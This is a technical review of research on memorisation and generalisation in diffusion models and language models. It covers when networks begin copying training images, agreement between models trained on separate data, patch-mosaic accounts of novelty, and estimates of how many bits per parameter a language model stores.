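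The two-point example also shows why the empirical score is hard to learn. At noise width 0.1, its slope is about −100 at each training point and 9,900 halfway between them. If the two points came from a standard Gaussian, that Gaussian's score at the same noise level would have a slope of about −1 everywhere. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit gentle functions before steep ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Bonnaire and colleagues think this bias is the likely cause of the delay.

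### A network with two learning speeds

Bonnaire and colleagues tested the idea on a network simple enough to solve mathematically. The network has two layers. The first multiplies the noisy input, a list of *d* numbers, by a matrix W of random numbers that never change, and passes the results through a fixed curve φ to produce *p* features. The second multiplies the features by a matrix A, the only part that training changes:

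s(y) = (1/√p) A φ(Wy/√d)

The training set is *n* draws from a *d*-dimensional Gaussian. Bonnaire and colleagues analyse one noise level at a time, in the limit where *d*, *n* and *p* grow large in fixed proportions.

Because the output is linear in A, the loss is a quadratic function of A, like a bowl. The shape of the bowl depends on a *p* × *p* matrix U, whose entries are products of pairs of features averaged over the training examples and the noise. Gradient descent on a quadratic bowl has an exact solution when the steps are very small. Along each eigenvector of U, the distance from the minimum decays exponentially with training time τ, at a rate set by the eigenvalue λ:

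remaining error ∝ exp(−2Δ(d/p)λτ)

where Δ is the variance of the added noise. The network learns directions with large eigenvalues quickly and those with small eigenvalues slowly, so the order of learning depends only on the eigenvalues of U.

In a large network of this kind, the features of each example behave like the sum of a linear part and a remainder. The linear parts of all the examples lie in the same *d* directions, which therefore have large eigenvalues, proportional to *p*/*d*. The remainder behaves like independent random noise for each example, so only that example contributes to a direction specific to it, and averaging divides the contribution by *n*. When *p* is much larger than *n*, the eigenvalue of such a direction is about v²*p*/*n*, where v depends on the curve φ and the noise level.

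The table gives approximate numbers of eigenvalues for the largest training set in their simulations, with *d* = 100, *n* = 3,200 and *p* = 6,400.

| Directions | Number | Effect of learning them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all examples | 100 | training and test loss both fall |
| Specific to the sample | 3,200 | training loss falls, test loss rises |
| Remaining | 3,100 | none on either loss |

Substituting the eigenvalues into the exponent gives two learning times. For the shared directions, *p* and *d* cancel, and the time does not depend on *n*. For the sample-specific directions, the time is proportional to *n*/(*d*Δv²), so twice as many examples take twice as long to memorise. In simulations with 400 to 3,200 examples, the training and test losses separated at the predicted times.

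The law is strictly linear only when the network is much larger than the training set. At low noise, the slowest sample-specific direction has an eigenvalue of about v²(√(*p*/*n*) − 1)², so it takes about 1.2 times as long as the simple estimate when *p* = 100*n*, and four times as long when *p* = 4*n*. For a given training set, widening this network therefore speeds up memorisation but leaves the first stage unchanged, whereas widening the U-Nets sped up both stages. When *n* exceeds *p*, this network lacks the capacity to memorise the training set, although a smaller gap between training and test loss remains.

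In the calculation, copying is delayed because each example supplies only 1/*n* of the gradient and no other example helps to fit what is peculiar to it. The delay cannot come from waiting for an example to be repeated, because the calculation assumes that every gradient uses the whole training set. This explanation agrees with the full-batch experiments, but it does not explain why the onset of copying in Marion and Wu's runs depended on the batch size.

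### Narrow corrections around each example

Favero and colleagues derived the same law without assuming Gaussian data or random features. They split the empirical score into the score of the underlying density and a remainder that depends on which examples are in the training set. When the noise is low, the remainder is mostly an inward pull around each training example, confined to a region about as wide as the noise. A network has to learn these local pulls to copy the examples. To test how quickly a network can learn them, Favero and colleagues defined small patterns of the same shape, which they call scorelets.

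Their argument applies to kernel regression, a method in which training on one point changes the prediction at another by an amount that depends on a similarity function, the kernel. Here the similarity depends only on the distance between the points. Very wide networks behave like this if their features barely change during training. As in the solvable network, each pattern has a learning speed given by an eigenvalue. For a scorelet, the average eigenvalue is about

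Cσ^ν / n

where C is a constant and ν describes how smooth the kernel is at short distances. The exponent is 1 for wide networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, and 2 for random features.

The factor 1/*n* appears because noisy versions of any one example make up only 1/*n* of the training data. The factor σ^ν comes from cancellation. On a line, the pull points right on one side of the example and left on the other. A smooth kernel spreads each correction to the other side, where the opposite correction is required, so the two nearly cancel when they are close together. Learning then depends only on the small change in the kernel over a distance of about σ.

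The time needed to learn the scorelets is therefore at least proportional to *n*/σ^ν. Halving the noise width σ doubles this minimum time if ν is 1 and quadruples it if ν is 2. The eigenvalues for the score of the underlying density do not shrink as the training set grows, so the time between learning this score and memorising the examples lengthens in proportion to *n*.

Favero and colleagues checked the formula on networks with one hidden layer. The onset of memorisation followed the predicted dependence on both *n* and σ, even when the network was initialised so that its features could change during training. Replacing SGD with Adam changed the onset by a constant factor, but it remained proportional to *n*. The formula therefore does not seem to require fixed features, although a network with one hidden layer is much simpler than a U-Net.

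### When generation settles on a copy

Both derivations concern low noise, but Bertrand and colleagues found that the early, high-noise steps of generation largely determine the outcome. They trained flow-matching networks on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA faces, then built hybrid samplers that followed the exact empirical formula for the first part of generation and the trained network for the rest. They started each hybrid from the same 256 noise images and measured each output's distance from the nearest training image.

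If generation switched from the exact formula to the network within the first 20% of the process, the images were as new as those the network produced alone. If the switch came at 40% or later, they were almost identical to the training images that the exact formula alone would have produced. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that new images arise because the network departs from the exact formula early in generation, when noise is high.

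The experiment shows that the network has to depart from the exact formula early to produce a new image, but it can't show that an early departure is enough. A sampler that followed the network first and the formula at the end would still finish on a training example, because the formula's pull grows without limit. The network therefore has to depart from the formula late as well. The low-noise theories explain this late departure.

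They may also explain part of the early one. The kernel argument holds only if the bumps around the training examples don't overlap, and in thousands of dimensions they separate while the noise is still heavy. But the argument's formula for the eigenvalue is accurate only for small σ, so it does not predict how long a network takes to fit the early part of generation.

### Too little capacity

A network may also produce new images because it has too few parameters to store the training set. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studied this with models whose size is easy to compare with the number of training examples. They drew the data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Each model was the exact denoiser for a mixture of *M* such clusters, and training adjusted the clusters' centres and shared width. Such a model can match the underlying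 density if it has as many clusters as the source, and it gives the empirical score if it has one zero-width cluster on each of the *n* training examples.

Buchanan and colleagues hypothesised that training leads to memorisation when storing examples gives a lower training loss than learning the true density. To find out when this happens, they compared two denoisers. One is the denoiser for the true density. The other stores *M* of the *n* examples and ignores the rest. In high dimensions, the losses of the two exceed that of the perfect fit by approximately

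true denoiser: d r²/(ψr² + 1)

partial copier: C (1 − M/n) d r²

Here r² is the variance within each cluster, ψ is the signal-to-noise ratio, and C is a constant between 1 and 2. With r² = 1, ψ = 1.5 and C = 2, the true denoiser's excess loss is 0.4*d*. The partial copier's is 2*d* when it stores almost nothing, and it falls to 0.4*d* when it stores 80% of the examples. Above 80%, the partial copier has the lower loss. Diffusion models train on many noise levels, so the crossover depends on how the levels are weighted, but for a given weighting it is a fixed share of *n*.

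They then trained models of many sizes and found that half of the generated samples were copies when the model's size was about four-fifths of *n*. For held-out combinations of settings, the predicted size was typically wrong by only one or two clusters. The theory predicted that the transition would be proportional to *n*, but the figure of four-fifths is partly a fit, because they chose the weighting of the noise levels to match the transitions in their other runs.

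The comparison leaves out training time, so it can't explain why the same network first generates new images and later copies training images. Favero and colleagues' image network began to copy during training even though its number of parameters stayed the same. Capacity determines whether a network can eventually copy, and Marion and Wu argue that the networks in standard use can.

Bertrand and colleagues give more weight to capacity. They trained a U-Net with 34 million parameters on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. It matched the exact formula closely for 10 pictures but less closely as the sets grew, and above about 3,000 pictures its samples moved clearly away from the training set. They attribute the mismatch to limited capacity. But larger sets also take longer to memorise, so varying set size cannot distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of training time.

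### Large learning rates

Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, propose that a large learning rate keeps networks from fitting the empirical score. In a one-dimensional quadratic bowl of curvature *a*, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*a*. If η*a* is greater than 2, the distance grows at every step, so training cannot settle in a minimum with curvature above 2/η. A network that fits the steep changes of the empirical score at low noise is in a sharply curved minimum, which a large learning rate makes unstable.

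A proof for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks shows that when the noise is low enough and the learning rate exceeds a threshold, every stable minimum has a higher loss than the empirical score, by at least a fixed amount. The threshold depends on the number and spacing of the examples and is proportional to the noise variance σ², so at lower noise a smaller learning rate is enough to prevent an exact fit.

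In an experiment with ten points in the plane, a network trained at a learning rate of 0.05 generated samples close to the training points. At a rate of 2, the samples roughly followed a Gaussian fitted to those points. The points came from a Gaussian, so this simplification did little harm, but it would lose most of the content of photographs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee better samples at higher learning rates.

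The delay before copying does not depend on this effect, since it also appears in Bonnaire and colleagues' solvable network, where the calculation assumes vanishingly small steps. Marion and Wu's networks copied even at the highest learning rate they tested. This is consistent with the theorem, because a network can reproduce pictures without matching the empirical score exactly. The theorem describes only where training can settle, so it does not explain why higher rates improved fidelity before copying began in those experiments.

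### Randomness in the training target

In ordinary training, each target points to a single training example, not to the weighted average in the formula for the empirical score, so targets are correct only on average. One hypothesis, which its proponent called "generalization through variance", is that this randomness keeps the network from memorising.

Bertrand and colleagues present two kinds of evidence against it. First, the randomness is almost absent for most of the generation process. Once a single training example has nearly all the weight, which happens early for CIFAR-10, the weighted average and the ordinary target are practically the same. They suggest that experiments in two dimensions were misleading because the randomness lasts much longer there.

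Second, they reduced the randomness directly. For each noisy image, they drew a group of 128, 256 or 1,000 training images that always included the original, and used the weighted average of the directions to all of them as the target. This makes the targets vary less without changing the function that minimises the loss. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the FID did not get worse, and it improved slightly but steadily as the group grew.

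However, FID does not detect copying, and one of Bertrand and colleagues' networks had a low FID against test images even though it had memorised its 1,000 training images. Counting copies over long training runs with both kinds of target would be a more direct test. The solvable network also supports their conclusion, because its training averages exactly over the noise, so its targets have no randomness, and memorisation still comes late.

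Network architecture alone is also unlikely to cause the delay, because the delay appears in U-Nets, in a transformer trained on text and in small fully connected networks trained on Gaussian points. Architecture may still affect which new images a model produces.

### What the theories leave out

The theories assume much simpler settings than those of practical image models. With Gaussian data, as in the solvable network, the score of the underlying density is linear, so all the useful learning before memorisation takes place in *d* directions, which the network learns at similar speeds. Photographs, by contrast, have shared structure at many scales, from edges to whole objects. The solvable network and the kernel argument also treat features as fixed and consider one noise level at a time, whereas a practical network changes its features during training and uses the same weights for every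 noise level.

Even so, Marion and Wu argued in May 2026 that the linear law and early stopping have "largely resolved" the question of why large models seldom copy. The two derivations support this view because they reach the measured law from different assumptions.

Marion and Wu call for a theory of what models learn in the intermediate stages of training, before they start to copy, because batch size and learning rate affected fidelity during these stages in their experiments. The linear law gives the length of this period, but not how good the pictures are at the end of it.

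Favero and colleagues' artificial grammar lets researchers measure what a model learns before it copies. The grammar builds strings of symbols from three levels of random rules. By an estimate from earlier work, a model needs about 256 examples to learn the first level, 1,024 for the first two and 4,096 for all three. Models trained on fewer than 4,096 strings produced fully valid strings only once they had begun to copy. With 16,384 training strings, more than 85% of the model's output was valid before copying started. Photographs have no known list of rules to check against, so it is much harder to measure how much of their structure a model has learned.

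## Two models trained on separate halves of a dataset

A diffusion model that does not copy its training pictures may still depend heavily on which pictures it was trained on. Researchers can test for this by training two models on sets with no pictures in common and comparing what they generate. With enough photographs, or if training stops early enough, the two models produce almost the same new faces. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so this agreement does not prove that they have learned the underlying density.

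### The same faces from different photographs

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of U-Nets on CelebA photographs shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. The two networks in each pair were trained on sets of the same size with no photograph in common. Before training, they removed near-duplicates, which could have put the same picture in both sets. After training, they started both networks from the same noise image and compared the results.

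| Photographs in each set | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | near-copies of their own training photographs |
| 1,000 | training photographs with some regions distorted |
| 100,000 | nearly identical new faces |

With 100,000 photographs, the faces no longer resembled pictures in either training set. A different network, trained separately on two sets of 20,000 small bedroom photographs, gave the same result. Although the two face networks mostly agreed, one pair of images diverged about halfway through generation and ended up showing different people.

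Every network trained for 1,000 passes, so each photograph had 1,000 exposures whether the set held 1,000 photographs or 100,000. The number of exposures therefore cannot explain why only the smaller sets led to near-copies. The linear law for the onset of copying does not explain it either, because with batches of 512, sets of both sizes had about two training steps per photograph. Capacity is a more likely reason, since the networks had 7.6 million parameters, more than the 6.4 million pixels in 1,000 photographs but far fewer than the 640 million in 100,000.

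### What agreement measures

Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores that two networks learn from independent training sets, s̄ the average score over all possible training sets of that size, and s* the score of the underlying density. At any noisy image,

E‖s₁ − s*‖² = ‖s̄ − s*‖² + E‖s₁ − s̄‖²

E‖s₁ − s₂‖² = 2 E‖s₁ − s̄‖²

The first line splits a network's expected error into squared bias, which is the error of the average network, and variance, which is the scatter around that average. The second line shows that the expected disagreement between the two networks is twice the variance. Close agreement therefore means that another sample of the same size would have produced nearly the same function. The second line does not include the bias, so agreement is no evidence that the function is right.

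Suppose the data take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the model can only fit a single Gaussian. Fits to two large samples will both have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. The two fits agree almost perfectly, but both have their highest density near 0, where there are no data.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance and say that this definition ignores bias. To look for bias, they examined how their networks remove noise. For each image, a network keeps some patterns and shrinks others, and the patterns it keeps tend to oscillate along edges and across smooth regions. On artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, the networks' denoising came close to the best performance that theory allows.

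The networks did less well on other images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained one on 100,000 pictures of disks that differed only in position, size and brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep just five patterns for such pictures, but the network also kept some oscillating patterns. They then applied the same rearrangement of pixels to 100,000 faces. An ideal denoiser would do as well on the scrambled faces as on the originals, since it could undo the scrambling, but the network did much worse. The preferences that help networks agree on photographs can therefore also lead them to the wrong answer. For real photographs, the evidence of low bias is mainly that the generated pictures look good, which they acknowledge does not guarantee it.

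### Agreement early in training

Favero and colleagues repeated the test during training, with two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces. At each checkpoint, they generated pictures from both models using the same starting noise and the same random numbers during sampling. The two models produced nearly identical pictures until memorisation began. After that, the pictures grew steadily less alike, and each model's moved closer to its own training set.

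So two models can learn the same score function without 100,000 photographs each, as long as training stops in time. But at this stage they also share an error. Favero and colleagues describe some of the faces on which the models agreed as inconsistent, with parts that made sense locally but did not fit together.

The two models may agree early in training partly because some properties of a dataset are easy to estimate from either half. Favero and colleagues cite earlier findings that diffusion models begin by learning a Gaussian approximation of their data, which depends only on the average picture and on how pixels vary together. Both are nearly the same in two halves of a large dataset.

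### Agreement without the hidden factor

Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, solved a model that learns only correlations. Their data are lists of *d* numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The variance is 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + β. The exceptional direction represents a hidden factor that affects many of the numbers together, as lighting or pose affects many pixels in a photograph, and β measures the factor's strength.

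The generative model estimates the covariance matrix Σ̂ from *n* samples and turns random noise z into a new sample by computing Σ̂^½ z. (Maillard and Goldt also allow a small correction to Σ̂, which the formulas below leave out.) They fit the model to two independent datasets and measure three overlaps, each the absolute cosine of the angle between two vectors:

- *m*, between a generated sample and the most similar training example
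- *q*, between the outputs of the two models for the same noise
- *Q*, between the two models' estimates of the direction with the most variance

The overlap *m* measures memorisation. It equals 1 for a single training example, and when *d* is much larger than *n* it falls roughly as

m ≈ √(2 log n / n)

With 100 examples, it is already down to about 0.3. The other two overlaps depend on the number of samples per dimension, γ = *n*/*d*. When *n* and *d* are both large,

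q = (average of √λ)²

Q = 0 if γ < 1/β², and otherwise Q = (β²γ − 1) / (β(1 + βγ))

where λ runs over the eigenvalues of Σ̂, which are the variances the model has estimated along its own principal directions. With fewer samples than dimensions, many of these are zero. As γ grows they all approach 1, apart from the one for the hidden factor, and *q* rises smoothly towards 1. The table gives values for a strong factor and a weak one.

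| Samples per dimension | Agreement *q* | Recovery *Q*, β = 10 | Recovery *Q*, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With the weak factor and ten samples per dimension, the two models give almost the same output for the same noise, but neither has recovered any of the hidden factor. Recovery starts abruptly at 25 samples per dimension. With the strong factor, it starts at one sample per hundred dimensions, well before their outputs agree. In both cases the factor barely affects the measured agreement, *q*, because *q* averages over all *d* directions and the factor is only one of them.

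Each overlap corresponds to a different measure of distance from the true distribution. Maillard and Goldt prove that *q* sets upper and lower bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension. *Q* governs the maximum-sliced distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions when both are projected onto a single line. In this model, agreement between the two models guarantees one kind of closeness to the true distribution, because a Gaussian model can represent Gaussian data without bias. Maillard and Goldt point out that the guarantee can fail for other data. If the data form several clusters and both models generate only the same few of them, their samples can be very close even though both models are far from the true distribution.

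Photographs need a modified measure. Broad patterns of light and dark vary much more than fine detail, so two models quickly learn the same direction of greatest variance, whatever else they have learned. Maillard and Goldt remove this effect by splitting each picture into waves of different frequencies, rescaling the waves to equal variance, and comparing the main pattern of correlation among the waves between the two models. On CelebA, this modified overlap rises sharply once there are enough photographs.

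They also shifted the waves in each photograph at random, which preserves the variance at every scale but destroys the correlations between waves. Two linear models fitted to the scrambled pictures agreed as well as models fitted to the originals, while the modified overlap stayed near zero. For linear models, a high *q* is therefore little evidence about whether they have learned the structure of a face. Trained U-Nets can learn much more than correlations, and the modified overlap in their samples, including those generated by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, rose sharply with more data. Those networks also came to agree on the structure of a face, but the similarity of their pictures alone would not have established this.

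### Mosaics of training patches

A new picture might consist of rearranged pieces of training pictures. This counts as extrapolation only if the new picture belongs to the distribution that the training pictures came from. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived a formula for how convolutional networks can recombine pieces in this way. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so the output at each pixel depends only on the patch around it, and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

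The empirical score compares the whole noisy picture with every whole training picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out which function minimises the training loss when the network can compare only patches and has no information about where a patch is. For pixel *j* of the noisy picture y, again leaving out any shrinking of the pictures, it is

s_j(y) = Σ_p w_p (p₀ − y_j)/σ²

w_p = exp(−‖y₍ⱼ₎ − p‖²/2σ²) / Σ_p′ exp(−‖y₍ⱼ₎ − p′‖²/2σ²)

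Here p runs over every patch of every training picture, p₀ is the centre pixel of the patch, and y₍ⱼ₎ is the patch of y around pixel *j*. As the noise falls, one training patch comes to dominate the weights, just as one training picture does in the empirical score. But each pixel has its own weights, so distant parts of the picture can draw on different training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if generation settles down, each finished pixel equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. (Near the edges, the blank padding that most networks add provides some information about position, and they adjusted the formula for this.)

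If the training set were one black picture and one white picture, a network that matched the empirical score would generate only those two pictures. A network that followed the patch formula, with patches of three by three pixels, could generate any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Black and white stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, but a lone black pixel on white does not. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

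Kamb and Ganguli compared each picture the formula predicted with the one a trained network produced from the same starting noise. They adjusted only the patch size at each noise level, and in the trained networks this size shrank as generation went on. On four collections of small pictures, including CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the median *r*² between prediction and output was about 0.9 or higher (1 is a perfect match). For U-Nets trained on faces, the formula did better when each pixel could draw only on training patches from the same position, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across photographs.

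The networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and the formula predicted these too. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a patch doesn't show how many legs the rest of the picture contains. Three-legged trousers are absent from both the training set and the underlying density, so they are recombination without extrapolation. An ordinary shirt that no training picture contains would be both recombination and extrapolation.

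Whether recombining pieces of training images counts as memorisation also depends on the size of the pieces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on only 100 pictures of bedrooms, and the networks generated combinations of patches from those pictures, which the researchers class as a type of memorisation. Kamb and Ganguli call their mosaics creative. The two judgements are compatible if the patches differ in how specific they are. A few pixels of edge or shading could come from thousands of photographs, but a recognisable corner of one bedroom carries information about that photograph. Small patches would also help explain why separately trained models agree, since two large sets of faces contain much the same small patches.

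The mosaic account is less complete for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another directly. On CIFAR-10, the mosaic formula's predictions of such a network's pictures had a median *r*² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for predictions from the empirical score. The network's pictures often looked as though it had formed a coherent object from the predicted mosaic. The formula also requires every patch in the training set. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) starts from the formula and looks for a simpler description that represents the training data with only a few parameters.

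Locality can prevent copying permanently only if the network never compares whole pictures. One of Kamb and Ganguli's networks meets this condition, because each output depends on at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 picture. Their U-Net can use the whole picture, and other U-Nets copied their training sets after long enough training. So a mosaic from a U-Net is more likely to be a stage of training than a fixed limit. Bertrand and Massias treat architecture and training dynamics as the two main hypotheses for why diffusion models produce new pictures, and suggest that both may be involved.

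### Rules learned before copying starts

In the artificial grammar of Favero and colleagues, the rules determine exactly which strings belong to the underlying density. Each rule replaces one symbol with a pair of symbols, and every symbol has several equally likely replacements. With three levels of rules, a string has eight symbols. There are 16 different symbols, so about 4.3 billion strings are possible, but only 262,144 are valid, or one in 16,384.

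The model trained on 16,384 strings saw only a sixteenth of the valid ones, but most of its output was valid before it began to copy training strings. It could hardly have achieved this by shuffling symbols, so it was extrapolating by applying learned rules to combinations it had not seen.

Favero and colleagues also trained a model on 1,024 strings of 32 symbols each from a grammar with five levels, far too few to learn the whole grammar. They estimate that a model needs about 144 strings to learn the lowest level, 432 for the two lowest and nearly 12,000 for all five. The errors at the two lowest levels fell at different times during training. The errors at the fourth and fifth levels became small only when the model started copying training strings.

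Before that point, the model's strings were valid over short stretches but not as a whole. Like the three-legged trousers, they were new but did not belong to the underlying density. Favero and colleagues then trained a second model on a separate set of 1,024 strings. The two models' outputs on noisy test strings stayed close until copying began, then diverged sharply. Before copying, then, both models had learned nearly the same function, which lacked the top levels of the grammar.

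Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, describes diffusion models as creating new data by combining features learned from examples. On this view, extrapolation is a kind of recombination in which the pieces are general features and rules. The validity of the result depends on whether the model has also learned how the pieces fit together over long distances, and learning this takes the most data.

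### Blends between copying and new images

In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) compare diffusion models to associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and recover them from damaged versions. An associative memory assigns an energy to every possible pattern, with low points at the stored ones, and recalls a pattern by moving towards lower energy. Storing too many patterns creates extra low points, called spurious states, which can be blends of the stored patterns.

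For a diffusion model that fits its training set exactly, the matching energy is

E(x) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

and the empirical score points downhill on it. With training examples at −1 and 1, this energy has a single low point at 0 when the noise width is 1 or more. Below that width it has two, which approach −1 and 1 as the noise falls. An exact sampler would therefore almost always leave the blend behind before it finished. Blends can appear regularly among finished samples only if the network does not fit the formula exactly, so they have to be looked for in trained networks.

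Pham and colleagues trained models on four image datasets, using 38 training-set sizes for each. From each model, they generated four times as many images as its training set contained. They counted an image as memorised if it was very close to a training image, as spurious if it was very close to another generated image but not to any training image, and as generalised otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the memorised share began to fall at about 4,000 training images, and spurious images were most common at 7,310. Both kinds became rare with still larger training sets.

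They also measured how much noise they could add to each kind of picture before the model failed to restore the original. Memorised pictures withstood the most noise and generalised pictures the least, with spurious pictures in between. This supports the idea that spurious pictures are stable states of the model that are not in the training set. It is weaker evidence that they are blends, because the test detects repeated output without checking what it is made of. A model trained on simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, could also produce near-duplicates because many real examples look alike.

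Pham and colleagues' simplest experiment, with points on a circle, shows how blending can turn into extrapolation. A network trained on two points reproduced them, and a network trained on nine developed low points that were not in its data. With 1,000 training points, the samples lay close to the circle all the way round. Blending two points on a circle by taking their midpoint always gives a point inside the circle, but the error shrinks as the points get closer together. For neighbours among nine evenly spaced points, the midpoint misses the circle by 6% of the radius, and for neighbours among 1,000, by about five millionths.

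## How many bits of its training data a language model can hold

Several of the image experiments suggested that a network can run out of capacity, but none measured how many bits a trained network holds. This is easier to measure in language models, because they assign an exact probability to every passage, and a probability converts directly into bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much can language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model's capacity is far too small for a modern training corpus but large enough for millions of individual passages.

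### Separating the data from their source

Morris and colleagues use "unintended memorisation" for information about the particular data and "generalisation" for information about the process that produced them. They define both through entropy, H, which is the average number of bits needed to describe something. Let X be the training set, G the process that generated it and T the trained model. Then

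total information = H(X) − H(X | T)

unintended memorisation = H(X | G) − H(X | G, T)

and generalisation is the total minus the unintended memorisation. The bar means "given", so H(X | G) is the number of bits that someone who already knows the process still needs to describe the data. Unintended memorisation is what the trained model saves that person.

If a coin lands heads 89% of the time, someone who assumes it is fair needs 1,000 bits to record 1,000 flips, while someone who knows the bias needs about 500. A model that has learned only the bias doesn't reduce the number of bits the second person needs, so everything it holds is generalisation. A model that has stored every flip saves that person about 500 bits, which are unintended memorisation.

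These entropies are averages over all the datasets and models that could have arisen, whereas a researcher has one of each. Morris and colleagues therefore turn to the shortest description of the particular data and estimate its length from likelihoods. A model that gives a passage x the probability p(x) can compress it to −log₂ p(x) bits. With a reference model q standing in for the process, the estimate is

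memorised bits of x = max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ q(x))

If a passage takes 250 bits to encode under the reference model and 160 under the trained model, it counts as 90 memorised bits. The estimate never falls below zero, because someone who has both models can always use the one that needs fewer bits. Van den Burg and Williams's leave-one-out score also compares two log probabilities, but its reference is the same kind of model trained without the passage.

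### Storage of random strings

Nobody knows the true process that generates ordinary text, so Morris and colleagues first trained models on strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random. The true distribution of these strings is known exactly, and no string contains information about another. If a model can encode a training string in fewer bits than the true distribution requires, the entire saving must come from storing the string itself.

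The total stored rose with the number of strings and then levelled off. The highest total, taken as the model's capacity, was 3.51 bits per parameter at half precision (16 bits to store each parameter) and 3.83 at full precision (32 bits). Doubling the precision therefore raised capacity by only 9%.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Their results clearly show the levelling off for a LoRA adapter (a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen model) with 197,000 parameters, trained for 128,000 steps.

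| Strings in the training set | Bits they carry | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.4 million | 620,000 |
| 4,096 | 2.9 million | 620,000 |
| 8,192 | 5.8 million | 653,000 |

Quadrupling the data increased the amount stored by about 5%. On random strings the models had never trained on, the measure stayed below 0.25 bits per string in every run, so it was not counting general patterns as stored data.

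When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter after 256,000 steps, close to the earlier figure for full precision. It had stored 3.04 after 16,000 steps and 3.62 after 64,000, and the amount was still rising slowly at 256,000. These are the amounts stored with a particular training recipe, and a better recipe might store more.

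Other kinds of data have given lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. They calculated that a model with seven billion parameters could hold more factual knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small models to complete random facts, each a subject and a relation with one correct object. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used arithmetic problems with random labels.

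| Study | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random strings, half precision | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings, full precision | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | random strings, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | about 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 1,560 to 49,920 random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | about 0.79 |

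Part of the spread probably comes from differences between the tasks. A model that learns random strings stores something about every token, whereas a model that learns labels must recognise a whole question to store one answer. The scoring also differs, since Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall of every fact, while the measure for random strings also counts strings that the model has partly learned. Capacity also depends on where the parameters are in the model. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about 37,000 parameters and found 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and 2.03 in the attention layers.

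Basareh and colleagues criticise the earlier experiments for tuning few settings and for fixing the number of training steps. With batches of *B* examples and *T* steps, each of *N* examples gets *BT*/*N* exposures on average, so larger sets get less training per example. Short training may therefore explain some of the levelling off. Basareh and colleagues instead gave each fact up to 40,000 exposures, and found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

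That figure suggests a far larger capacity because it leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With 49,920 facts, the table made up 99% of the parameters. Once Basareh and colleagues counted it, storage levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter. Their criticism is a good reason not to treat 3.6 bits per parameter as a fixed constant, but their figures don't suggest that it is much too low.

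### From storing passages to learning patterns

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text. As the reference, they used a large model trained on much more text of the same kind. When the training set was small enough to fit within a model's capacity, the model stored the passages. With larger training sets, unintended memorisation fell. Sharing a fixed capacity among more passages would by itself leave fewer bits for each, but the models were also learning patterns that help with new text.

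Test loss rises as the data approach the model's capacity, then falls again once the data exceed it, a pattern called double descent. The usual explanation for the rise is that a model just large enough to fit every passage has to use nearly all its parameters to do so, which leaves few solutions that also suit new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that the loss falls again because a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them.

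Suppose that a regularity of grammar takes up 1,000 bits of a model's capacity and saves one bit on each training passage in which it occurs. If it occurs in 500 passages, learning it saves 500 bits, while using the same capacity to store passages directly saves 1,000 and so lowers the training loss more. If it occurs in 50,000 passages, learning it saves fifty times as much as storing passages. This trade-off disappears when a model has enough capacity to store all its training data, because storage alone can then bring the training loss close to its minimum.

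This is consistent with the image experiments, in which models generated new pictures before they began copying training images. Those experiments followed one model through training, whereas Morris and colleagues trained models for a long time on datasets of different sizes and compared them at the end. A model that ends up storing all its data may have learned general patterns earlier in training.

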